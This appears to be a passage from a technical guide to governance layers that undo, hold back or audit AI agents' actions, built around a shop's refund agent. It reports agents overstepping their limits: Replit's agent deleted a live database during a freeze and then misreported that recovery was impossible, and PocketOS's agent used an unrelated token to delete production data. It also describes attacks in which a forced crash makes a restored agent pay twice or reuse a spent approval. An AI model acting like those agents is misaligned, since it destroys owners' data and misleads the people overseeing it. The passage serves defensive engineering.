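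STRATUS repaired faults at no less than 1.5 times the rate of the best earlier agents on two benchmarks of cloud faults, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The tests used three old models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the success on complex problems to the ability to undo a failed repair and try another, but the comparison doesn't isolate that ability because the systems also differ in other ways.

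### Working on an isolated copy

An agent can change the live system and have it restored from a saved state afterwards, or it can work on an isolated copy, which leaves the live system unchanged until the work passes a check. Suppose the shop asks its agent to clean up duplicate customer records. The software copies the database, the agent edits the copy, and a check tests whether any orders have disappeared. If the check passes, the software merges the changes into the live database. Otherwise, it deletes the copy. The software also has to save the version number of each original record so that it can detect whether a customer changed their address while the agent was working.

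The isolation covers only what the shop has copied. If `send_email` still works while the agent edits the copy, customers will receive real emails about changes the shop may discard. The governance layer should refuse or hold calls to outside services until the merge.

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, built a data-analysis agent that works in cycles. In each cycle, it explores the data without changing it, runs some code and checks the result. If the result passes, the software adds it to a workspace where nothing is ever overwritten. If it fails, the software keeps the attempt out of both the workspace and the agent's memory, and the agent retries up to twice. The check looks for program errors, has a model review the work, and uses a second, very small model to estimate whether the evidence supports the code.

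Sun and colleagues tested the agent on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-science tasks that draw on 1,700 files. With Qwen3.5-397B, it scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code running the same model. With GLM-5.2, the gap was much smaller (77.4% against 74.2%), and the cost per task was $0.61 instead of $0.12.

Some of the gain may come from the extra exploration and checking. A second experiment, on one of the benchmark's six subject areas, is better evidence for isolation. When Sun and colleagues let failed attempts change the workspace and memory, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. A failed step can therefore do harm even if it affects nobody outside, because the model keeps reading it.

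The agent only analysed files in these tests, so it needed no compensating actions. For work that reaches other systems, Sun and colleagues envisage reusable skills (packages of tools and instructions) with compensation built in. Whoever writes a skill would then have to supply the compensating action, and the experiment did not test how well this would work.

### Holding effects back until a final commit

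The layer can also store the agent's requests and run them only when the task is complete. It saves each call with its arguments and deletes the saved calls if the task fails. This suits emails best, because an email that hasn't left the shop's server doesn't have to be recalled. *Kairos*, the monitor that holds back effects while the agent keeps working, is built on this idea.

The method fails when the agent needs the result of one action to choose the next. If the confirmation email has to include the payment company's reference number, the agent can't write it until the refund has gone through. The agent must also know that the refund is still pending, or it may tell the customer that the money is on its way.

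Even when every action can wait, the layer has to release them one at a time, so the refund might succeed and the next action fail. Two-phase commit, a database technique, deals with this by requiring every system to guarantee that it can finish before telling any of them to do so. For the shop, the payment company and the stock system would both have to support the technique. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), a framework for coordinating several agents, rejects two-phase commit because it needs more coordination and can leave agents blocked while the outcome is uncertain. It uses compensation instead.

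### The saga

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem set out a systematic way to compensate for completed actions in *Sagas* (1987), a paper about database operations that run for a long time. Treating such an operation as one indivisible unit could slow down everything else that needed the same data. A saga divides it into smaller steps, each of which either completes or changes nothing, and pairs each step `T` with a compensating action `C`:

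```text
normal run:         T1 → T2 → ... → Tn
if step Tj fails:   C(j−1) → ... → C2 → C1
```

The failed step changed nothing, so compensation starts with the step before it. It then works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the shop gave a customer store credit and the customer used it to order a toaster, the software would have to cancel that order before withdrawing the credit, or the shop would be left with an unpaid order.

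Suppose a customer reports that they have sent back an unopened kettle. The agent's task is now a saga with three steps:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Refund $80 | Charge the card $80 again |
| T2 | Add one kettle to the stock list | Remove it from the list |
| T3 | Email the customer to confirm | None that recalls the email |

The refund goes through, but the stock system rejects the second step because the warehouse has received no parcel. The saga stops and runs C1, which charges the $80 back to the card if the customer has agreed to this. T3 never runs, so the shop has not promised anything in writing.

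If the agent had sent the email second and updated the stock third, the same missing parcel would have stopped the saga after two completed steps. The software would then have to compensate for the email and the refund, in that order. It could only compensate for the email by sending a correction, so the customer would read that they had been refunded $80 and later that the refund was cancelled. Putting the email last avoids this, because no later step can fail. If the email fails, the shop can send it again and has no reason to take back the refund.

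The same reasoning suggests updating the stock before paying the refund. A stock list is easy to correct, and the update would have revealed the missing parcel before the refund was paid. In general, the steps that are hardest to undo should come last. But the agent picks the order as it goes, so the shop needs an execution-path rule that blocks the confirmation email until the log contains a successful stock update and refund.

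Sagas also give up some protection because other people can see each completed step before the saga ends. The customer may spend the $80 before the shop takes it back.

### Who supplies the compensating action

To run C1, the software needs the name of the tool that reverses a refund and the arguments to give it. In a travel example, Chang and Geng specify the compensation for each booking in advance. A flight booking is reversed by cancelling it and paying the airline's fee, and a hotel booking by cancelling it under the hotel's policy. SagaLLM stores each step's inputs and outputs outside the model, along with a map of which bookings depend on which. However, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find each compensating action, work out its arguments and write the code that runs it.

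Chang and Geng's experiment tested planning more than undoing. In March 2025 they gave Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 four scheduling problems, including one about getting guests to a wedding. At 1:00 p.m. an accident tripled travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek's new plan had one guest, Pat, set off for the airport at 1:05, although Pat had arrived there at 12:40. This mistake is a good reason to keep the log outside the model, because a model that has lost track of completed steps can't reliably undo them. Chang and Geng state that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also call o1's plan feasible. They give no success rates, and nobody cancelled a real booking.

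RAC, which Perera and colleagues built for existing agent frameworks, records every tool call in a permanent log before the call runs and adds the result afterwards. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the fault looks temporary, then uses a model to find an alternative tool. If that fails too, RAC compensates for all the completed calls in reverse order and reports to the agent what RAC has done.

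To find the compensating action, RAC first checks the settings that the application's programmer supplied, then the tool's own description. If neither identifies one, RAC asks a language model. Perera and colleagues propose an addition to the Model Context Protocol, `x-compensation-tool`, that lets the owner of `book_flight` name `cancel_flight` as its reverse in the tool's description. The language model also works out the compensating action's arguments when nobody has specified them, for example by finding the booking reference in the original call's result.

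If RAC finds no compensating action, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption. It is the opposite of fail-closed design, and in the shop it could make RAC treat a sent email as having no effects to undo.

Perera and colleagues tested RAC mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash and left the model to find the compensating actions. On τ²-bench, with added tool failures, an agent using RAC succeeded in 97% of airline runs and 100% of retail runs, compared with 82% and 90% without RAC. A run could also count as a success if the agent handed the problem to a person and left no side effects. This matters most in the telecom tasks, where SagaLLM succeeded in 100% of runs but completed the task in only 2%, while RAC completed it in 99%. RAC used 176,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) in these tasks, while SagaLLM used 100,000.

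Three harder problems involved failures that the instructions didn't mention. The table gives the number of successes in three runs. The second method is the ordinary agent with instructions on how to recover.

| Problem | Model | Agent alone | With instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
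| Machines fail permanently | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Third of three flight bookings fails | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flight problem is the closest to a saga because the agent has to cancel two bookings after the third fails. RAC cancelled both in two of three runs with the weaker model and in none with the stronger one. With Gemini, Perera and colleagues recorded 15 compensations, although two cancellations would have been enough. Three runs are too few to rank the methods. The SagaLLM results also come from a version that Perera and colleagues had to repair because the published code didn't run.

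Compensation can also run out of control, and in a real shop each unnecessary compensation could be a charge to a customer's card. When Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits for the problem with permanent failures, it went through ten rounds of replanning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before aborting.

Kang and colleagues compared POLAR with a simplified register of compensating actions adapted from SagaLLM, which they don't claim to reproduce exactly. The register raised average scores for four of six models in airline tasks but lowered them for five of six in retail. Their tasks lacked the tool failures that Perera and colleagues added, so compensation may help mainly when tools fail and otherwise hinder legitimate work.

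### What a governance layer can do by itself

A governance layer can coordinate these methods by refusing `delete_record` until the software confirms that a copy exists, logging every call and its result, and starting the reversal when a later step fails. Tallam lists six interventions that a layer should be able to order: rolling back an action, pausing it, escalating it, modifying it, deferring it and narrowing the agent's permissions. None of the five verdicts in ACS triggers a reversal, so an organisation using ACS would have to start one from its own code.

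A governance layer can undo an action only if the tool or its owner supplies an inverse. If the payment company offers no way to charge a refunded card, for example, staff can use the log to identify the wrong refund but not to recover the money. A language model can only choose from the inverses that exist.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a log helps an agent recover when it has no inverse tools and cannot check the remote system. The study ran 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription, with two small Llama models. In each trial an action succeeded but the confirmation never arrived, so the agent couldn't tell whether it had worked. Among trials in which the agent could do the task without the fault, an agent that simply tried again recovered in 42.77%, and an agent with only its own log recovered in 43.89%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.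 The log came from a recovery system that Sah and colleagues had deliberately stripped down, so the result is little evidence of how well the full version works.

They also labelled each request so that the server could recognise a repeat. Recovery rose to 100% on the three workflows whose servers supported such labels. The agent's software can attach the label, but the label has no effect unless the server's owner has built support for it.

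Few agent designs include any means of reversal. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, or about 6%, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. A careless search is unlikely to explain the gap, because several search rounds looked specifically for work on rollback and governance.

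The exact count of 27 is less certain, because when a second person labelled a sample, the two agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as involving rollback. The 27 also include different kinds of system: some correct an agent's memory, some compensate for a half-finished task, and some undo an effect in the outside world. The shop needs the last kind for refunds, and Ding and colleagues consider it the rarest. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had been corrupted, or what it cost.

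Where a reverse action does exist, it needs permission like any other action. To reverse refunds, the shop would have to add a tool that charges customers' cards, which is more dangerous than the refund tool. An agent that could call it freely might charge any past customer, so only the governance layer should be able to call it. A rule could then allow a charge only if the log contains an unreversed refund of the same amount to the same card. A cap on the number of reversals per hour would stop a loop like SagaLLM's.

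If the decision point fails halfway through a saga, a fail-closed layer would also refuse the reversal. A shop issuing a refund could have the decision point approve the refund and its reversal together, so that the enforcement point can run the reversal during an outage. The approval for the reversal should cover only that refund and expire after an hour, to limit the risk of acting on an outdated decision. For larger sums, the shop may prefer to wait for a person.

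## Where rollback fails

An undo that would have worked right after the agent acted may do damage later if other people have changed the system since. Suppose the agent rewrites a shop's returns page at noon, and a colleague corrects the phone number on it at one o'clock. At two, staff notice that the agent got the returns policy wrong, and they restore the copy saved before noon. This fixes the policy but also brings back the wrong phone number.

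### Later work by other people

Waghmare and Sufi tested this situation on small text files. Their software made the agent's edit, sometimes added a colleague's later edit, and then tried to remove the agent's edit in one of three ways.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if the file is unchanged since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original text restored | Original text restored | Original text restored |
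| A colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague edited the same line | Colleague's edit lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |

Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight tests that included a later edit. These tests covered just two situations, each repeated on four versions of the file that differed only in characters and line endings.

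A three-way merge can undo an agent's edit to a file while keeping changes a colleague made afterwards, such as a corrected phone number. The software compares the file as it was before the agent's edit, just after it, and now. Changes between the first two versions are the agent's, and changes between the last two are the colleague's. If they are in different places, the software can remove the agent's changes and keep the colleague's. If both changed the same line, it leaves the file alone for a person to sort out.

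Databases have the same problem, but it is easier to miss there. In one test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo procedure deleted the table along with the row. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check against that state would have passed. Anyone testing an undo procedure therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there.

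For a changed value, the undo command can include the value it expects to find. If the agent changed a kettle's price from $80 to $8, staff could reverse it like this:

```sql
UPDATE products SET price = 80
WHERE id = 12 AND price = 8;
```

If a colleague has since set the price to $75, the command matches no row and changes nothing. Waghmare and Sufi's conditional updates worked this way. They restored the old value if nobody had changed the row since, left the newer value in place if someone had, and kept later changes to other rows. The database's own `ROLLBACK` command could not undo the tool's change, because the tool had made it permanent before returning a result.

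Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, has a documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes). This worked for ordinary commits, but when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work, the undo restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. In another test, a colleague had committed after the agent did. The instruction to go back one commit then removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. Waghmare and Sufi's registry had classed the commit tool as restorable (R1), and they now treat that label as conditional.

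They also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved drafts. Reopening the tab brought back text from a plain text box in the Chromium and Firefox versions they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor, the kind with buttons for bold and italics, didn't come back in any of the three. Pages that saved every change on the user's computer recovered the full draft everywhere. One test page had saved only the first edit, and in Safari the reopened tab showed that older draft. This may be worse than an empty box, because the user might send the old text without noticing. (The researchers operated Safari differently from the other two, so the browser itself may not explain the difference.)

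Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular claims about undoing, so the results show that the failures can happen but don't measure how often they do. All the later edits came after the agent had finished. A colleague who saves a change while the undo is running could cause further problems that nobody tested.

A governance layer can apply the same precaution to every reversal. It can log the version number or value that each action leaves behind, and block an automatic reversal if the current state no longer matches. A person then has to decide what to keep. This will happen more often when more people work on the same data, so the shop should expect automatic reversal to work better for a customer record than for a busy stock list.

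### An agent that has lost its record of a payment

Restoring the agent can cause trouble even when nobody else has touched anything. Many frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's conversation and working state, so that a crashed task can resume without starting again. The checkpoint covers the agent but not the payment company. With the cracked kettle, the sequence could go like this:

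1. The agent reads order 4417, and the framework saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent calls `issue_refund`, and the payment company sends the customer $80.
3. The program crashes before it saves the result.
4. The framework restores the checkpoint, in which the customer is still waiting for a refund.
5. The agent calls `issue_refund` again, and the customer now has $160.

The agent's second call is reasonable given the conversation it has, so a better model might make it too. The shop's $100 limit on total refunds per order would stop the second payment only if the total comes from the payment company or from a log that the restoration didn't change.

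In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar sequence using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restored checkpoint, and in none of the ten runs without one. The test was small and used only one model, but the cause is general. A survey of 12 agent frameworks found user reports of similar problems in all of them. CrewAI users reported duplicate emails, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges. None of the frameworks guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. Google warns in its documentation for the Agent Development Kit that rewinding an agent can't undo its effects on other systems.

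The crash may be deliberate. Zheng and colleagues point out that a payee who also runs a service the agent contacts after the payment has a reason to make the agent crash. Each duplicate payment would look normal in the bank's records.

Rollback can restore used approvals in the same way. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's record, and the agent receives a single-use token as proof. If the agent uses the token and an employee later rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval, the token is back in its memory with no sign that it has been used. In the experiment, both attempts to reuse a token on a different customer succeeded when the service checked only the token's signature. All attempts failed when the service kept its own list of used tokens.

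Schrock's signed approvals would prevent the switch to another customer, but each approval carries a single-use number, and the list of used numbers must survive any restoration of the agent. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), which describes a system for running long-lived agents, applies the same principle to permissions. A restored agent gets back only the permissions that are still valid, so one withdrawn on Tuesday doesn't return with Monday's checkpoint. The checkpoint files also need protection, since anyone who can edit one can change the agent's record of what it has already done.

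### Request identifiers

Payment services have long had to handle repeated requests, because networks lose replies. The usual solution is for the caller to attach a label, called a request identifier, to each request. The service stores the label with the result. If another request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again. The labels in Sah and colleagues' tests worked this way.

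The simulated bank in Zheng and colleagues' experiment could recognize a repeated request by its identifier, but the agent wrote the identifier itself. After the rollback it wrote a new one, so the bank treated the second payment as a new request. Ordinary programs can avoid this by sending exactly the same request again. A language model might not reproduce its request exactly, even at the setting meant to make its output repeatable, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text.

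The governance layer should therefore create the identifier, and it should store it outside the checkpoint. That leaves the problem of recognising the second call as the same refund. Suppose the agent gives the reason for the refund as "kettle arrived cracked" before the crash and "kettle broken on arrival" after it. An identifier computed from all the arguments would change with the wording. The shop could leave the reason out, but each choice of fields has its own errors:

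| What the identifier is based on | Restored agent rewords the reason | Restored agent asks for $75, not $80 | Customer is owed a second refund of the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random number from the agent | Pays twice | Pays twice | Pays correctly |
| All the arguments | Pays twice | Pays twice | Pays if the reason is worded differently |
| Order and amount | Recognises the repeat | Pays twice | Wrongly treats it as a repeat |
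| A case number for each returned item | Recognises the repeat | Recognises the repeat | Pays correctly, under a new case number |

The last column matters if, for example, a customer bought two $20 mugs and reported one as cracked on Monday and the other on Wednesday. Case numbers work best in all three situations if the shop's own software issues them and the agent can't open a new case for the same kettle. The shop also has to use case numbers in the first place, and many actions, such as sending an email, have no natural equivalent to a case number.

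ACRFence is a proposal for tools where nobody has worked out which fields matter. It would sit between the agent and its tools and log every action that can't be undone. After a restoration, a small language model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details that normally vary, such as times and reference numbers, and checking whether the agent is trying to do something different. If the agent requests the same refund again, it receives the stored result and no money moves. If the call differs in substance, such as by sending the money to someone else, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier log entry. The agent can then continue only by explicitly starting a new branch of the task. ACRFence also warns the agent before it tries to reuse a spent token.

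Zheng and colleagues haven't built it, so nobody knows how often the model would be wrong. They acknowledge that the model could misjudge a call and that an attacker could fool it. The shop has four tools, so it can write down the important fields by hand and get the same answer every time. A company with hundreds of changing tools may have no better option than a model, but it should still use fixed identifiers for payments.

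### When nobody knows whether the action worked

Suppose the payment company doesn't reply to the refund request. The request may have been lost, so the customer hasn't been refunded. Or the company may have paid and its reply was lost, so a retry could pay the customer twice. The governance layer needs a third status for unknown outcomes, because recording either success or failure here would be a guess.

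Before sending a request, Zhang's system saves a note of what it is about to do. If it crashes before receiving a definite result, the action keeps the status "unknown" after the restart. The system may look for a receipt if the outside service allows it. It must not treat the missing reply as proof that nothing happened, or simply send the request again. If the status stays unresolved, the system can mark the task as needing attention.

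For the kettle refund, the layer would store an identifier, send the request and, if no reply came, search the payment company's records for that identifier. If the refund is there, the layer can mark it as successful and tell the agent. If not, the layer should wait and look again, because the company may still be processing the request. Sending the request again is safe if the company recognises repeated identifiers. Otherwise, a member of staff has to find out what happened before anyone tries again.

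Lost replies also affect the recovery methods in the previous section. RAC would treat a lost reply as a temporary fault, so its retries need a request identifier to be safe. Compensation, by contrast, risks reversing an action that never happened. If a saga treats the silent refund as completed and charges the customer's card to reverse it, but the refund never went through, the shop has taken $80 from someone it already owed $80.

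While the outcome of a refund is unknown, the shop's rules should count the refund as paid, so that the customer can't get a second one by writing in again during the delay. However, a customer whose refund failed has to wait until staff have checked.

### Replit, July 2025

The best-known losses of real data were simpler than these cases. The agents had access they didn't need, and after they deleted the data, people had to find a surviving copy.

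Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with the AI agent on Replit, a platform for creating and running software. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, during a freeze when it was supposed to change nothing. It had received repeated instructions, including eleven warnings in capital letters.

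The missing control was a separate development database. The agent was testing its work on the database that held the live records, and Lemkin hadn't realised this. Nothing outside the model enforced the freeze either.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. It was wrong, though accounts differ on how the data was recovered. LatestLY reproduces a July 18 post in which Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", while Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so its answer was a guess, and it nearly stopped Lemkin from trying. Staff should get recovery instructions from the platform's documentation or its engineers, and write them down before they need them.

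Replit responded by separating development and live databases. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes checkpoint rollback for development databases and restoration to a chosen point in time for live ones. However, according to Replit's guide to checkpoints, rolling back to a checkpoint leaves the database unchanged by default. A user who rolls back a bad session without selecting the database option could therefore end up running old code on data the agent has already changed.

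### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it encountered login credentials that didn't match. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the database. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request, which deleted the live database in nine seconds. The backups that Crane could see disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

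Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could do anything in the account. Crane says that Railway offered no narrower tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that it did, but concedes that its website didn't make clear which one to choose. A deletion made through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but one sent by a program took effect immediately. A check on the agent's declared tools might not have caught the deletion, because the agent used a general web request and a stray credential.

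At first, PocketOS could restore only a three-month-old backup. Renters arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The old backup also no longer matched data held outside PocketOS. The payment company Stripe was still charging newer customers who had no account in the restored database.

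Railway later recovered the full database, and both companies confirmed this, according to an April 30 report (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The data probably came from the off-site copies Railway keeps in case of disaster. Abdelwahab mentions these copies but doesn't say outright that they were the source.

Customers could not have counted on this, because after a similar deletion on April 13, a Railway employee told another customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). Railway has since extended its 48-hour undo period to deletions through the API (*Changelog #0288*, May 1, 2026), and Abdelwahab says that the company now delays deleting the backups too.

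### Later cases

In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal web project. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's account from Reddit. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. The command can use a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that the software empties first, and the agent specified the live database as the shadow. This reset all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews.

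The developer had not set up a separate test database, a restricted account or a confirmation step. A rule that judged commands by name might not have helped, because a comparison sounds harmless and it was one argument that made the command dangerous. Backups and copies held elsewhere restored most of the data, but the developer still had to rebuild parts of the site.

More recently, an agent deleted files that weren't in a database. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported on November 6 that Claude had deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes of William Baude, who teaches at the University of Chicago. Baude recovered them through Dropbox.

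People are more likely to publicise dramatic losses than dull ones, so these cases don't show how often agents destroy data or how often people recover it. They do suggest that the shop should keep its backup in a separate account, under a credential that neither the agent nor its server holds. Staff should practise restoring the backup. After a real restoration, they should keep the agent switched off until they have compared the database with the payment company's list. If they restore last night's copy and start the agent at once, every customer who received a refund this morning will still appear to be owed one.

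## Recording why the layer allowed or refused an action

Comparing a restored database with the payment company's list shows staff which refunds went out, but not why the layer released them. People who ask for an "interpretable" agent may want to know why the layer gave its verdict or why the agent proposed the action. The shop can explain the verdict from saved data, because the layer applied written rules to known facts. A decision record can't settle why the agent proposed the action, because the agent relies on a language model, whose account of itself may be wrong.

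### One refused refund

A customer returns a $1,200 coffee machine, order 5102. A manager approves the full refund at two o'clock. At three, a colleague who doesn't know this refunds half of the order by hand. At 3:20 the layer runs the rules once more before releasing the money, and one of them refuses any refund larger than the amount left on the order. A full record of the refusal could look like this:

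```yaml
record: 20771
time: 2026-12-01T15:20:04Z
agent: support-agent
proposed_action:
  tool: issue_refund
  order: 5102
  amount: 1200
context:
  order_total: 1200
  refunded_so_far: 600
  days_since_delivery: 9
approval:
  approver: manager-07
  time: 2026-12-01T14:00:31Z
  amount: 1200
rules:
  file: shop-refunds
  version: 14
  hash: 5be0c2
engine: 0.3.1-beta
rule: within-order-balance
verdict: deny
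reason: exceeds_order_balance
```

The `context` block holds the facts that the rules used, as they stood at 3:20. The approval belongs in the record even though the layer refused the refund, because a later reader might otherwise assume that the manager had said no. The hash (shortened here) identifies the exact text of the rule file, because an employee could edit the file without changing its version number.

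Microsoft's May 2026 draft requires less. Each audit entry must contain the policy's name, the matching rule, the verdict, a snapshot of the context and the time, but the approver and the policy's version are not required. Policies that adapters enforce must carry a version, and the software must be able to list the differences between two versions. However, an auditor with only the entry wouldn't know which versions to compare. They could work it out from the date only if the organization also logged when each server received each update.

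### Replaying the decision

An auditor who doubts the refusal can run it again:

1. Fetch version 14 of the refund rules from the archive and check its hash against the record.
2. Load the rules into the same version of the engine.
3. Submit the saved action, context and approval.
4. Compare the new verdict and the deciding rule with the recorded ones.

If the engine returns deny under `within-order-balance`, the auditor has confirmed that the archived rules and the recorded facts lead to this refusal. If it returns anything else, someone may have changed the record or the rules, or the original verdict may have depended on something nobody saved.

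The auditor has to replay the decision with the saved facts, not current ones. Suppose the colleague's $600 refund bounces the next day because the customer's card has expired. The order then shows no refund, so a replay with current data would return allow, and the auditor might conclude that the layer had malfunctioned.

The rules also have to give the same result each time a decision is replayed. Microsoft promises this for ACS 0.3.1-beta, provided that the manifest, the snapshot, the running mode and the outputs of any outside programs it consults stay the same. If a rule reads the clock or queries a live database, the decision can't be replayed unless the operator saves the value the rule received. For the path rules that Kaptein and colleagues describe, the record also has to include the relevant earlier steps, or the running values that summarise them.

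ACS's lack of memory helps here because the shop only has to save one snapshot. If the decision point kept its own history, as Tallam proposes, the shop would also have to save that history as it stood at each verdict.

Replay can't show that the saved facts were true. If the adapter had left out the colleague's refund, the original verdict would have been allow, and every replay would have given the same verdict. Microsoft's draft suggests signing the fields as another way to protect them from a compromised agent. If the order system signed `refunded_so_far`, an auditor could check that the number came from that system and that nobody had changed it on the way.

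Saved snapshots can also be used to test new rules. The ACS examples include named snapshots, each with the verdict a policy should return. The shop could build a similar set from last month's records, run a proposed $150 limit against it and read the refunds whose verdict changes. This works for single verdicts but not for whole conversations, because an agent that received a different verdict might have acted differently afterwards.

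### When a model supplied one of the facts

Suppose a model rates a complaint about a cracked kettle as "suspicious", so a rule escalates the $80 refund to a manager. If the shop saved the rating, an auditor can replay the rule and get the same escalation. ACS guarantees identical verdicts only if outside outputs, including the model's rating, stay the same. It doesn't guarantee that the model would give the same rating again.

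The auditor can't replay the judgement in the same way. They could send the message to the model again, if the provider still offers that version, but the rating might differ. If the model answered "suspicious" in 14 of 20 attempts, the auditor would know that the rating was unstable but not what in the message had caused it. The shop should still save the model's version, its instructions and the exact text it received, because nobody can run this test without them.

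The shop loses the ability to work out what would have changed the verdict. Nobody can calculate which words would have made the kettle complaint look genuine, whereas it is clear from the rule about order 5102 that a $600 refund would have passed.

Combined scores have a milder form of this problem. The earlier email to an outside address scored 0.55 against a threshold of 0.5, although neither the rule about sensitive data nor the rule about the number of steps would have held it alone. The record therefore has to list both rules' scores and the threshold, so that an auditor can replay the decision exactly. But one correct explanation of the refusal is that the same email would have scored 0.49 after three steps instead of five, and the layer would have released it. The person whose email was held would learn nothing useful from that, although the shop might reconsider the rule about steps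 because of it.

### Explaining a verdict to someone who has to act on it

The simplest explanation is the rule that decided the outcome. In Microsoft's draft, the engine stops at the first matching rule in order of priority, so an entry lists only one rule even when the call breaks several. The draft's standard check on tool calls also stops at the first failure. If the $1,200 refund had also been going to the wrong card, the agent would have corrected the amount, tried again and been refused again. The layer can avoid this by evaluating the remaining rules after a deny, for the explanation only, and returning every reason at once.

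A second kind of explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision. For order 5102, that is reducing the refund from $1,200 to $600. For a refund refused because it was requested 45 days after delivery, the change would be a delivery date 15 days later, but nobody can change when the order arrived. The shop should offer only changes that the agent or customer can properly make, and otherwise explain how to ask for an exception.

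Even a change that the agent can make may be a bad suggestion. In the refund experiment with a $500 ceiling, the agent sometimes issued a $500 partial refund that the customer hadn't agreed to. A message that merely gave $600 as the maximum could have the same effect. It would be better to include the next step:

> Refused: $600 of this order has already been refunded, so at most $600 remains. Do not request a smaller refund yet. Tell the customer about the earlier refund and ask whether they have received it.

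In the gift-card case described earlier, the returned reason was enough for the agent to correct the payment method and finish the task. Microsoft's examples vary in how much they would help. From "Deletion blocked by org policy", an agent can learn that trying again is pointless, but not what to do instead. The message attached to a rule is also optional in the draft and empty by default, so a rule can block a call without any explanation from the rule's author.

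ACS separates a short reason code from a longer message. Codes are easier to count than free text, so the shop can find, for example, that `exceeds_order_balance` has tripled since Monday, which may mean that staff and the agent are refunding the same orders.

### How much a refusal should reveal

The agent may repeat anything it receives to the customer, even if the customer is lying. If the layer tells the agent that the fraud team has flagged an account, a persistent customer can probably get the agent to disclose it. If the agent answers "that order belongs to someone else", a stranger guessing order numbers learns that the order exists. The layer should give the same answer for an order that doesn't exist and one that belongs to another person.

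The shop can write a different explanation for each reader. For a refund refused because of a fraud flag, the three might be:

| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Customer | The shop can't complete the refund automatically; staff will review it; a reference number |
| Agent | The code `needs_staff_review`, the reference number, and an instruction not to try again |
| Auditor | The full record, with the rule, the flag and the date on which the fraud team set it |

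The agent's version leaves out anything the customer isn't allowed to know. In ACS, the message is text for the host, so the shop's software can decide how much of it to pass to the model.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. An honest customer whom the fraud team flagged by mistake can't correct an error that nobody mentions, so a vague refusal should come with a way to reach a person who can read the full record. A secret limit may also not stay hidden for long. A customer whose request for $400 goes to a manager can ask for $200, and then for $100, which the layer pays at once. Unless the shop also limits repeated attempts on the same order, it gains little by hiding the limit. It could publish the limit instead, since the rule works whether or not the customer knows it.

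### Detecting changes to the log

An employee who sent a refund to a friend might edit the record afterwards, as might an attacker who had taken over the server. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. The software computes each entry's hash from the entry's own text together with the hash of the entry before it:

```text
hash 1 = H(entry 1)
hash 2 = H(entry 2 + hash 1)
hash 3 = H(entry 3 + hash 2)
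```

Here is a log of three entries, with invented four-character hashes in place of the much longer real ones:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow, refund $80, order 4417 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Deny, refund $1,200, order 5102 | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Allow, email about order 5102 | a94b | 30d2 |

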